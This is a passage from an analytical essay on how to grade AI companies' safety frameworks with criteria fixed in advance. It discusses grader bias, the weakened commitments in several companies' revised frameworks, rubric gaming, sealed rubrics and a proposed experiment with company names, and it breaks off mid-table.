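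Ebersole's experiment is a better guide because its participants kept their opinions about day care throughout. When they chose between the two methods, they didn't know which one would support their view. Committing to criteria first can therefore reduce bias even in a grader with strong views, provided the grader can't foresee which companies each criterion will help.

Graders can partly predict how their criteria will affect a company's score before its new framework is published. Anyone who knows how often Google DeepMind hedges can expect a severe rule about hedging to lower its score, no matter how early the rule is set. But a grader who in 2025 gave a lot of weight to promises to pause development might have expected this to help Anthropic, which later retreated from its promise. The more a new framework differs from the company's previous one, the more early criteria probably protect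 against bias.

In the contest, people did better with rules from someone else than with their own, so a scorecard could have one group write the criteria and another apply them. The Future of Life Institute partly does this, but its staff would have to write much more precise scoring rules to get the benefit.

Even a small bias in applying agreed criteria could matter more than the choice of criteria. The 0.36-point penalty in the engineering department is 9% of the full scale. If SaferAI's scorers had marked OpenAI down by the same share of the scale on every criterion, its score would have fallen from 33% to 24%, level with G42. Nothing suggests that they did, and people who grade AI companies may have no bias comparable to the one about women in engineering. But a much smaller bias could reorder companies a percentage point or two apart.

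The department's way of detecting bias would work well for safety frameworks too. Blair-Loy and colleagues recommend that every rubric include a criterion that someone can measure independently, so that suspicious scores stand out. A framework rubric could include how many risk areas the company states a threshold for, or how many days before release it promises to finish testing. If a reviewer gave different scores on that criterion to two companies with the same number, someone could ask why.

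Graders may be biased in favor of companies they dislike, as well as against them. In the replication of the police chief experiment, men seem to have shown the opposite bias from the original, perhaps because they wanted to look fair. For the same reason, SaferAI's scorers could as easily have been too strict with G42 as too lenient. Fixed criteria limit both errors, and a test of whether they help should measure both.

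## Can fixed criteria show that a company has weakened its framework?

A revised framework is the best test of a fixed rubric. When graders compare two companies, they are also comparing organisations with different sizes, products and reputations. Applying the same criteria to two versions of one company's framework removes most of those differences and leaves the change in the text. The criteria also predate the new version.

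The comparison still depends on the scorers. SaferAI scored OpenAI's unchanged framework twice, and its scores for individual parts differed by up to five points. A grader measuring a revision should therefore score both versions together, ideally without knowing which is newer, instead of comparing a new score with one from the year before.

### Two revisions that SaferAI tracked

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. The table shows some of the changes that cost the companies marks.

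| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | Criteria that lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outsiders will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted documents | Outside verification and audit |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | xAI will notify law enforcement immediately | xAI "may" notify them | Escalation, information sharing |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | The company will update its safety arguments after new tests and threat models | It "may" update them "if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
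| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | One threshold is a model that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate | The model speeds up research substantially compared with "historical rates" | Thresholds, risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | No provision on competitors | The company can justify a release by how little risk it adds to competitors' models | Risk tolerance |
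| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils review the company's plans | An "appropriate governance function" reviews them | Advice and challenge |

This is good evidence that the written commitments became weaker, because anyone can compare the two texts, and it takes little interpretation to see that "may" is weaker than "will". It is poorer evidence of what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could improve its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or could have learned that its first commitment was a poor one.

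Outsiders could tell these apart more easily if the company explained its changes, but neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a change log or reasons for these changes. The rules have since become stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must explain how and why they changed a framework, and California requires companies to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

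xAI also dropped its draft's thresholds for dangerous abilities, an important change that isn't in SaferAI's list. The final version still contains numerical limits, such as the one on lying, but they apply to how a model behaves once its safeguards are in place. xAI names several tests of dangerous abilities without giving a score that would count as dangerous, and says it plans to add more thresholds. A grader who checked only for "a numerical threshold" would miss this change, so graders would need separate criteria for what a model can do and how it behaves.

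Total scores can hide a weaker commitment. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% overall in July 2025, when version 2.0 of its framework was current, and 20% again for version 3.0. The company's governance score fell by five points, while its score for identifying risks rose by five. Inconsistent scoring could explain some of this, but the company did add harmful manipulation as a risk area and remove the names of its councils at the same time.

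Even a company's score on a single criterion can look reassuring after the company weakens that part of its framework. Google DeepMind still has the highest score of the twelve companies for monitoring its safeguards, 75%, and Stelling and colleagues quote the weakened "may be updated" sentence as the reason. Since they also report that this score fell, the earlier version must have earned 90% or 100%, the only higher scores on their scale. A reader who compared Google DeepMind only with its competitors would miss the drop.

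### Anthropic's version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic made the most disputed revision of any framework. Its original policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) replaced this with a much narrower promise to delay development as needed only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also separated the safeguards it plans to adopt itself from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Many of its own plans are now public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" instead of firm commitments.

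The new policy also added reporting duties, which the Future of Life Institute describes in its summary of version 3.2. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, the safeguards against them and its reasons for continuing. One reason can be that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models. If that is a major reason, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. An outsider must review any report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions.

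Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe depends on what several developers do, so a company that adopts strong safeguards regardless of what its competitors do could do more harm than good. On this view, if Anthropic alone stopped development, other companies, perhaps less careful ones, would still build dangerous models.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Version 2.2, the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, supports this. In a passage they quote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. But the employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

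Many people did get that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone who took a job there because of the pause commitment would have reason to feel misled, even if a careful reader could have found the exception.

Another objection is that if each developer's duties depend on what its competitors do, one company that relaxes its safeguards gives the rest a reason to follow. The Future of Life Institute warned of "a collective race to the bottom". It reported that Stuart Russell, one of its reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading of Anthropic's policy, which still requires the company to assess and justify the risk. But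 a company that can justify a release by pointing to its competitors could release a model whose risk it would otherwise consider too high.

A grader can record the change without settling how firm the old promise was, which the two sides dispute. If a criterion gave full marks for a promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate, whatever competitors do, version 2.2 would lose some marks for its exception and version 3.0 would lose more. The score would fall between versions, though by less than someone who thought the old promise was absolute would expect.

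Anthropic also explained itself better than xAI or Google DeepMind had. Stelling and colleagues cite its extensive public reasoning as proof that companies can be open about such changes. However, Anthropic's published list of versions has a redline (a copy with the changes marked) for each of the three versions after 3.0 but not for 3.0 itself, so readers must find many of that version's differences themselves.

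Grading also has to keep up with revisions. The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between 2 April and 8 July, an average of about one every five weeks since version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet covers version 3.2, although version 3.3 had taken effect eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

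The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised three other companies for weakening their promises to stop, and called this a "moving goalpost". Axios took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | From April 2025, halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, with possible changes if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
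| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0: put release or development on hold | Version 2.0: a response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no commitment |
| Meta | Stop development at the "Critical" level, and do not release at the "High" level | From April 2026, continue with safeguards in both cases |

Google DeepMind's and Meta's changes are easy to see because the old and new passages deal with the same decisions. OpenAI's first passage is about releasing a model and its second is about developing one, so the wording alone doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standard. The provision on competitors is a clearer concession, though it requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than the competitor.

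OpenAI also dropped a commitment to look for new categories of risk. In its first framework, the company set up a team effort to find them and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. According to Stelling and colleagues, no company now scores above 10% for a commitment to look for unknown risks. A grader who had scored OpenAI's first framework on this criterion would know that the company used to do better, while one who began in 2025 would see only a weakness shared by the whole industry.

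The institute reported these changes together in July 2026, but they happened at different times. Between its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Anthropic and Meta weakened their promises to stop. Google DeepMind had already dropped its promise by September 2025, and OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. If the panel had given much weight to the lost promises, Anthropic's and Meta's grades should have fallen most.

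### Why did Anthropic's grade rise?

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's also rose. The Future of Life Institute published a numerical score for each framework in winter 2025 but only letter grades in summer 2026.

| Company | Version graded, winter 2025 | Winter grade | Version graded, summer 2026 | Summer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 | C+ (2.65) | 3.2, with a second framework | B- |
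| OpenAI | 2 | C+ (2.55) | 2, unchanged | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | C+ (2.45) | 3.1 | C |
| Meta | 1.1 | D+ (1.62) | 2 | C- |
| xAI | August 2025 | D+ (1.50) | August 2025, unchanged | D |

Anthropic's rise may be tiny. A B- starts at 2.7, so the company needed only another 0.05, although it could have gained almost 0.35. The winter scores for this domain fit a panel of six graders. If there were six, their grades for Anthropic added up to 15.9, and one person raising theirs from a B- to a B would have been enough:

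(15.9 + 0.3) / 6 = 2.70

The grade could also have risen without any reviewer changing their mind. Two of the eight winter reviewers left before the summer edition, and one new reviewer joined. If one of the six graders had given Anthropic a C and then left, the average of the other five would have been 2.78, a B-.

xAI's result shows how far grades can move for reasons unrelated to the text. Its framework hadn't changed, but its score fell by more than 0.2, at least four times what Anthropic needed to gain. Alibaba Cloud went from an F to a D- without publishing a framework at all.

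The panel also had more Anthropic material in summer than in winter, when it graded only the Responsible Scaling Policy. The added document was the Frontier Compliance Framework, from March 2026, which covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation and defines large-scale harm using the same figures as California's law. Reviewers praised Anthropic for its definitions, thresholds and threat modelling. They could reasonably have decided that the two documents together were better than the old policy, even though the promise to pause was weaker.

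Under the institute's grading scale, a company can earn a higher grade by describing its process in more detail while promising less. A framework deserves a C if it lacks clear thresholds or governance details, and a B if it covers the main risks with defined thresholds and oversight. The scale has no criterion for whether the company would ever stop development. Meta's new framework is more detailed than its old one. It adds loss of control as a risk area and names the executives responsible for decisions.

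Some of the credit may have been for commitments that weren't new. The summer grading sheet describes Anthropic's yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures as "a positive change from previous commitments". But Stelling and colleagues had already given version 2.2 a score of 75% for the same review, and the institute's own winter report mentions Anthropic's provisions for independent audits. A reviewer who relied on the sheet could have rewarded Anthropic twice for one commitment. With fixed criteria and scores for both versions, the institute would have seen that this commitment hadn't improved.

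Google DeepMind's lower grade may reflect a similar problem in reverse. Version 3.0 had dropped the names of the councils that reviewed the company's plans, but the winter grading sheet still listed them, labelled as coming from version 2.0. The first point on the summer sheet is that the company has identified no decision-making body. Reviewers may therefore have penalised Google DeepMind in 2026 for removing the names in 2025. Under a rule that only the current version counts, the loss would have been recorded in the winter edition.

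The pause commitment had no indicator of its own in either edition. The summer sheet on frameworks mentions Anthropic's move away from firm commitments under "Culture", and the sheet for existential safety, a separate domain, gives a fuller history of its pause promise. Anthropic's grade in that domain also rose, from a D to a D+. One reviewer might have taken marks off for the lost promise and added more for the new framework, while another might have given the promise no weight. Both could sincerely criticise the change and still raise the grade, so the panel's comments don't contradict its grades. But because the weights weren't fixed, outsiders can't tell how much the lost promise lowered Anthropic's grade, if at all.

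SaferAI's rubric should show that loss, though probably not in the total score. It groups promises to pause with thresholds and related rules, and the group carries about 16% of the weight. If Anthropic lost every mark it had for pausing, it could make them up by defining its thresholds better. Its new Risk Reports might not raise its score much, since SaferAI chose its criteria before they existed.

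SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose report doesn't include the new scores. Readers can check whether Anthropic's framework became weaker by comparing SaferAI's old and new scores for the commitment to pause, and the passages SaferAI quotes for each. The Future of Life Institute could run a similar check by asking the six reviewers who served on both panels to grade versions 2.2 and 3.2 side by side, first without the compliance framework and then with it. A separate grade for the commitment to pause would show whether the reviewers' criticism had affected the result.

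## What is lost when criteria are fixed before the document exists?

Graders who fix criteria before a document exists can't base them on what they would learn from reading it. Companies can also write the document to suit the criteria. And the criteria may leave out a risk, or a good way of handling one, that nobody had thought of when the graders wrote them.

### Learning what matters by reading

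People often find out what they want from a piece of work only after they have seen examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine people who had built products with language models. The participants had up to 40 minutes to write tests for a simple task, in which a model read 100 tweets and described up to three well-known people or things in each, without listing hashtags. They marked the model's answers as good or bad and chose criteria for automatic checks, with help from a tool that suggested some.

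Five of the nine participants wanted to change their criteria as they graded. They thought of new criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that people can't completely settle their criteria before judging any outputs.

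That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people in a short session on an unfamiliar task. Someone who has graded safety frameworks for years has already done much of this learning. But frameworks are far more complicated than lists of names, and the criteria used to grade AI companies have drifted too. Wang and colleagues rewrote their tests while scoring the White House commitments, and STREAM drew on faults noticed in recent system cards.

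But criteria can also drift without graders learning anything. The two participants may have realised that their rule about proper nouns was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to fit what the model could do. A grader who planned to require outside testing of every model, then found that no company promised it, could relax the rule for either reason.

Later work has found both useful and harmful changes to criteria. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one person checking the criteria of an AI scoring tool already had a criterion for blood loss, and added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) used experts' comments to refine rubrics, bringing them closer to reference rubrics in four of six fields. The refined rubrics covered more of what mattered, but in some fields they gained excessive or inappropriate criteria.

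*Rubricon* (2026) presents an automated method for writing rubrics. In a medical example, adding ten criteria lowered agreement with a human expert's rubric from 0.63 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. After the system dropped the misleading ones and kept seven, agreement rose to 0.68. Practice alone may not help graders tell good criteria from bad. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbots' answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

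Graders can do much of their learning on older frameworks. One participant in Shankar's study thought everyone should have to look at "at least 20 examples first", and the twelve companies with frameworks have published at least 20 versions between them. But a trial run won't reveal every change the criteria need. Two participants graded between five and ten answers before choosing any criteria, and one of them still changed criteria later.

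Graders can put anything they learn from the new document in a separate list, labelled as later additions and given its own score. If a company gets 41% on the original criteria and 30% once the additions count, readers can judge whether the additions are fair. Teachers solve this differently, by revising the rubric and regrading everyone's work. That holds all the students to one standard, but it doesn't show whether the teacher changed the rubric with a particular student in mind.

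### Writing to the rubric

Companies can see from a published rubric what to write, and the rubric is easiest to satisfy when it gives credit for including a commitment, as SaferAI's mostly does. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that promises third-party audits and scores well, even though its auditors lack the expertise or independence to find anything. They also warn that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

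Their results show that copying could raise a company's score most in governance, where a framework with the best provision for each criterion would earn 75% and the median is 20%. Because governance is a quarter of the total, a company at that median could gain almost 14 points overall by changing only its framework's text.

Some of those promises would be hard to fake. Anthropic is the only company that describes a role like executive risk officer, and if a competitor announced one but left it vacant, outsiders would probably notice. They would find it much harder to tell whether an appointed officer could overrule the chief executive.

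The Future of Life Institute gives two examples of policies that are good on paper but have little practical support. It gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. xAI's framework has thresholds, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breach to a release decision. A grader can anticipate cases like Meta's by pairing each criterion about a policy with one about the company's record, as the institute does for whistleblowing.

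Specific criteria leave less room for bias, but a company can also see from them exactly which sentence to add. Broad criteria such as GovAI's "credibility" are harder to satisfy by adding a sentence. As Alaga and colleagues acknowledge, they are also less helpful to a company that wants to improve, because they give it a sense of what to improve but not how. Companies can write for a reader's general impression as well as for a checklist. Some evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* valued apparent effort and length more than factual accuracy, so a long, polished framework might do well with graders who have no checklist.

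The clearest evidence that companies respond to known criteria is in what they disclose. Examples include AI21's model card and IBM's use of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's sample answers. Companies also get credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the participation of five leading companies as a first that gave the public critical new information. The companies may not have participated for the credit, since the survey also let them describe unpublished practices.

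The evidence is weaker for frameworks. Five large developers expanded theirs as American and European deadlines approached, presumably in response to the law, which is also a set of published criteria. The Future of Life Institute thought the results had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. We would expect this if companies were working through a list of required subjects. But the companies also had newer models to cover, and there is no public record of one adding a passage to improve its score.

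Sometimes the purpose of a rubric is to get companies to write to it. A transparency index exists to get information published, so once AI21's model card was online, the company's motive for publishing it hardly mattered. Alaga and colleagues likewise hoped that public grades would start a "race to the top". In a safety framework, however, the text is only a sign of what the company will do, and improving the text without changing the behaviour could mislead people. Alaga and colleagues use the term "safety washing" for presenting a framework as better than it is.

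Even a promise made for show can have some value where the law can hold a company to it, as in California. Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation there, but copying a competitor's firm promise is riskier than adding a vague one. Graders can make empty promises riskier by giving full marks only to commitments that an outsider could catch the company breaking.

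Graders who can still revise their criteria can tighten one when they see how companies might satisfy it with little effort. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute began asking companies about each outside tester's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on them, so a company can no longer present a dependent contractor as independent without hiding those ties. Developers who train language models on rubrics have a similar problem. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that some of the criteria added during training were meant to prevent gaming, such as a rule that an answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". A similar rule would count against a safety framework padded with long lists of possible safeguards.

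### Public or sealed criteria

A grader can prevent companies from tailoring their frameworks to the rubric by keeping it secret and publishing only its hash until the grades are ready. But then a company that sincerely wants to improve gets no guidance from the rubric, and outside experts can't point out a badly drafted criterion until it has already affected a grade.

A sealed rubric also works only once, because the grader has to publish it with the grades. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that a rubric sealed in the spring could have been public while several versions were released by the autumn. A grader could also cheat by sealing five different rubrics in obscure places and later revealing the one that gave the desired result. To rule this out, the grader should prominently announce a single hash before the framework comes out and say which document the rubric will apply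 to.

| | Public rubric | Sealed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the date | Anyone can see when the grader published it | The hash proves it once the grader reveals the rubric |
| Tailoring by companies | Possible, whether they improve or only add text | Impossible unless the rubric leaks |
| Help for companies | They know what the grader wants | None before the first grade |
| Correction of mistakes | Outsiders can object before grading | Outsiders can object only afterwards |
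| Use on later versions | Unlimited | The grader needs a new rubric each time |

Exams usually have a public syllabus and secret questions. A scorecard could do the same by publishing its indicators and sealing some of the detailed checks. For example, the public rubric might include a commitment to independent audits, while the sealed checks cover who pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, and whether the company can block the report. A company that had improved its audits would probably do better on both parts. If a company's score rose only on the public part, it may have tailored its framework to the rubric.

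Regulators can't use sealed criteria, because companies need to know the rules they could be fined for breaking. For a voluntary scorecard, the choice depends on whether it is mainly meant to improve frameworks or to measure them. SaferAI wants companies to improve, so a fully sealed rubric would defeat much of its purpose.

### Risks and safeguards that nobody foresaw

Alaga and colleagues thought their list had probably missed factors that would later prove critical, because frameworks were so new. Later scorecards have had the same problem when measuring harms. The Future of Life Institute admits that its measures of current harm probably understate problems such as psychosis linked to chatbots and the loss of people's ability to think independently, because they rely on benchmarks and documented incidents. It added two indicators in 2026 and plans to broaden the domain further.

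Some criteria can cover a new risk without naming it. SaferAI asks whether a company has a process for discovering unknown risks, and GovAI asks whether it keeps its framework under review. A company that noticed a new danger before any grader did could get credit under either criterion. Such criteria should stay useful longer than a list of dangers, though a company can also satisfy them with a vague promise to look for new risks.

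A fixed list can also penalise a company for a good approach that its writers didn't foresee. When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, someone who had given him feedback on the project objected that it required particular countermeasures somewhat arbitrarily. The criteria on releasing models appeared to let a company publish a model's weights if it had a good way of assessing the risk. But they also rewarded measures that a company can't consistently impose once anyone can download the model, such as checking customers' identities, so a company could carefully assess an open release as safe and still lose points. The critic also thought that some of the measures weren't worthwhile for the models of the time, and that the problem was probably inherent in this kind of scorecard.

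Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He suggested that a company should pass if it either checked identities or showed that it was ready to do so and had set a reasonable threshold for starting. He hadn't put much effort into such distinctions because he didn't think they would change any company's score at the time. He added that capturing every nuance could make a scorecard harder to understand.

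His solution is sensible, but it makes the criterion easier to satisfy on paper. The same discussion raised the worry that companies could get points just for saying they would act later. One participant refused to accept such statements for security and wanted companies to demonstrate that they could protect their models. A grader could accept plans for measures that a company can put in place quickly, such as identity checks, and require proof for measures that take years to prepare.

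SaferAI also allows for more than one approach. A company that doesn't rigorously test its own models can still get full marks on some criteria by having outsiders test them. But the scorers had to think of that alternative beforehand, and a company may come up with one they didn't consider.

A company may also reject part of the list and explain why. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI acting autonomously, arguing that studies of how likely these risks are lack mature methods and often have no clear theory of how the harm would occur. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying what it left out. The low score may well be right, since weak studies don't show that a danger is small. Still, readers should know whether Cohere lost marks for giving no reasons or for giving reasons that the scorers found unconvincing.

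To handle such cases, a grader could let companies propose an equivalent to any required measure, publish a ruling on each proposal, and show the score with and without the equivalent. This reintroduces some of the discretion that fixed criteria are supposed to remove, but readers can see where the grader used it and how much it changed the score.

### Fixing indicators, weights and scoring thresholds separately

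A grader doesn't have to fix every part of a rubric at the same time, and loses more by fixing some parts early than others. In the table, a scoring threshold is what a framework must contain to earn a given score.

| Part of the rubric | What graders may learn by reading | What companies can exploit | What new developments change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Something important is missing | Each one names a subject to mention | The list becomes incomplete |
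| Weights | Probably little | They show where extra text earns most | Some risks become more important |
| Scoring thresholds | The line is in the wrong place | They show the least a company has to write | An old standard becomes too easy |

New risks weaken the indicators most, but they are also the easiest part to fix, because a grader can add new indicators without changing the original score.

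The weights given to criteria seem fairly safe to fix early. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. They didn't know that one idea appeared both times. Their overall ratings of that idea were only moderately consistent, and one person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently treated as a real change of view. But the relative importance they placed on qualities such as originality and feasibility remained stable.

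Three weeks is much shorter than the time between editions of a scorecard, and some risks will become more important as AI improves. Experts also disagree about how to trade one aim against another. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gains in privacy can reduce fairness and gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and there is no accepted framework for choosing between them. A grader who fixes the weights makes these choices for every reader, but can avoid this by publishing the score for each indicator and letting readers change the weights. A reader of AI Lab Watch asked for this in 2024, and Stein-Perlman promised a spreadsheet.

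Scoring thresholds are the hardest part to get right, because people's standards rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes almost 1.3 million votes from a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can reject both as bad. The models were all fixed versions, yet people became harder to satisfy, without changing their minds about which model was better. For fourteen pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for every pair. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

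Graders may become stricter as companies publish better frameworks. Written thresholds limit this, which makes it easier to compare scores from one year to the next. But they also allow a framework to keep a score of 50% after most experts have stopped thinking it deserves one.

Chen and colleagues found that they could remove most of the drift by checking how verdicts on other unchanged models had moved in the same month. This cut the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Scorecard graders could re-mark a few old frameworks for the same purpose. If they mark those frameworks ten points lower than they did a year earlier, a ten-point fall in a company's new score is probably due more to stricter grading than to changes at the company. The graders could correct for the difference or, if they think the stricter standard is right, write it into the thresholds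 for the next edition.

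## How would one grade on criteria set in advance, and test whether it helps?

Nobody appears to have preregistered a grading of an AI company's safety framework or system card. The closest examples are two preregistered studies of AI models. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether models grade a document differently when its filename changes. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models treat the companies that made them more leniently. A grader could preregister a rubric too, and existing scorecards already include most of the other steps.

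### From draft to published grade

The grader first drafts the indicators, perhaps starting from the elements that METR found in existing frameworks, such as conditions for halting a release. The grader then tries them on old frameworks, where mistakes do little harm. Reed and colleagues did something similar with STREAM. They scored three older system cards, partly to learn which items companies would find hard to satisfy, so that later versions of the standard could account for this. The trial should include vague frameworks as well as firm ones, because vague wording causes most of the arguments.

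The grader then writes an example for each score, ideally using real sentences from the trial. Two people may disagree about whether a gap is "minor" but still agree on which of two sample sentences a new one resembles. The rubric also needs a rule for incomplete answers. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), which concerns reports of medical studies, gave AI raters a strict one, which was to count anything vague, implicit or partial as not reported and not to infer what the text left out.

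The next step is to set the weights, evidence rules, method of averaging and any pass mark. This step is easy to skip. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems in high-stakes fields, recommends setting minimum scores before the results arrive, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit them. The paper acknowledges that its own trial had no such minimums. The system averaged 0.92 in that trial, but it would have failed on two dimensions if the minimum had been 0.80 on each.

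The grader then publishes a dated copy of the rubric, or only its hash if the criteria need to stay secret. The grader can still correct the rubric before the framework comes out, as long as the earlier copy stays available. Popov updated the first registration twice and links to all three versions.

Once the framework is published, two people score it separately and keep their first scores on record, even if a discussion changes their minds. The organiser logs every departure from the rubric, with the passage, the reason and the effect on the total. If companies can comment on draft scores, the log should also include any resulting changes. Graders put any criteria they think of while reading in a second list with its own score.

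| Step | Closest existing practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft indicators | Every scorecard | At SaferAI, separate people to write and apply them |
| Try them on old documents | Reed and colleagues scored three older cards | Scores for newer cards after the trial |
| Write examples for each score | Stelling and colleagues describe seven scores and quote the passages behind each result | A set of sample passages chosen in advance |
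| Fix weights and evidence rules | Stelling and colleagues and the *AI Transparency Atlas* publish their weights | A public date for the final version |
| Publish or seal a dated copy | GovAI's rubric and STREAM | Published grades for later documents |
| Score separately | Wang and colleagues did this for every item | Detailed tests written before scoring |
| Log deviations | Wan and colleagues list changes between editions of their index | A log of changes made during scoring |
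| Report later criteria separately | Apparently none | A second score |

### One indicator, worked through

Suppose a grader is preparing for frameworks that companies will publish in 2027. One of the grader's ten equally weighted indicators is "The company commits to stop developing a model if it can't make the model safe enough." The trial on older frameworks supplies an example for each score.

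| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The company must stop | Meta's first framework: stop development at the "Critical" level |
| 75 | The company must stop, but can change the rule under stated conditions | OpenAI, April 2025: halt at the "Critical" level, with possible changes tied to competitors' releases |
| 50 | The company must stop only in circumstances that it judges for itself | Anthropic, version 3.0: delay only while it believes it has a significant lead |
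| 25 | The company may stop | Google DeepMind, version 2.0: a response "may involve" a hold |
| 0 | The company makes no commitment | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |

Another grader might give Anthropic's promise 25 instead of 50. Graders should debate this before the next framework comes out. The grader also writes a rule that when a passage doesn't fit any example, each scorer picks the closest one, the main grade uses the average of their scores, and the log shows both scores.

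A company then publishes a framework with the sentence "We will pause development if all other leading developers verifiably agree to do the same." This example is invented, but companies have made similar statements. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause in 2026, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time, but neither promised to act first.

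One scorer gives the sentence 50, because the company would have to stop if the condition were met, and Anthropic's promise is the closest example. The other gives it 0, because the company would never have to stop on its own, however dangerous its model. Both readings are reasonable, because the rubric's examples cover promises that might lapse but not promises that might never take effect.

The average score for the two readings is 25. If the other nine indicators average 40, the company's total is 38.5. The log also includes the totals under each reading, which are 41 for the first and 36 for the second. Another company that uses the same sentence also gets 25, whatever the scorers think of that company.

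The scorers also decide that the rubric should have asked whether a company has a workable plan for a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that the 2026 proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The scorers add this criterion to the second list and give the company 50, because it promises to join a pause but leaves out the same details. With the new criterion the total would be 39.5, but the published grade remains 38.5. The criterion can go into the main list for the next edition.

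### An experiment with company names

This procedure would let readers see how graders reached a grade, but it wouldn't show whether setting the criteria early had made the grade fairer. To find out, researchers could ask people to grade the same text under different company names.

The text would be a short, invented framework that could plausibly have come from either of two companies with different reputations, such as Anthropic and xAI. It would have to avoid terms that identify a company, such as "Preparedness Framework". Half the graders would see one company's name on it and half would see the other's, and the researchers would tell them afterwards that the framework was invented.

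All the graders would get the same list of indicators and the same amount of time, and all would have to write down their weights and a rule for each score. The "fixed" group would write these down before seeing the text or learning the company's name, and couldn't change them later. The "open" group would first read the text with the company's name on it, and could revise their criteria until they handed in the grade. This would separate the effect of setting criteria early from the effect of making them detailed, which Quinn's experiment with teachers could not do.

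Suppose the open group gives the text an average score of 46 when it carries Anthropic's name and 38 when it carries xAI's, a name effect of 8 points. If the fixed group's averages are 43 and 40, its name effect is 3 points, so fixing the criteria reduced the effect by 5 points.

To tell such a reduction from chance, the researchers need enough graders in each of the four cells (two names, each with fixed or open criteria):

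n per cell = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two name effects, in standard deviations of the graders' scores. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 4 appears because the result combines four averages, each with its own random error. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point reduction means d = 0.5.

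| Difference between name effects (d) | Graders per cell | Graders in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32 | 128 |
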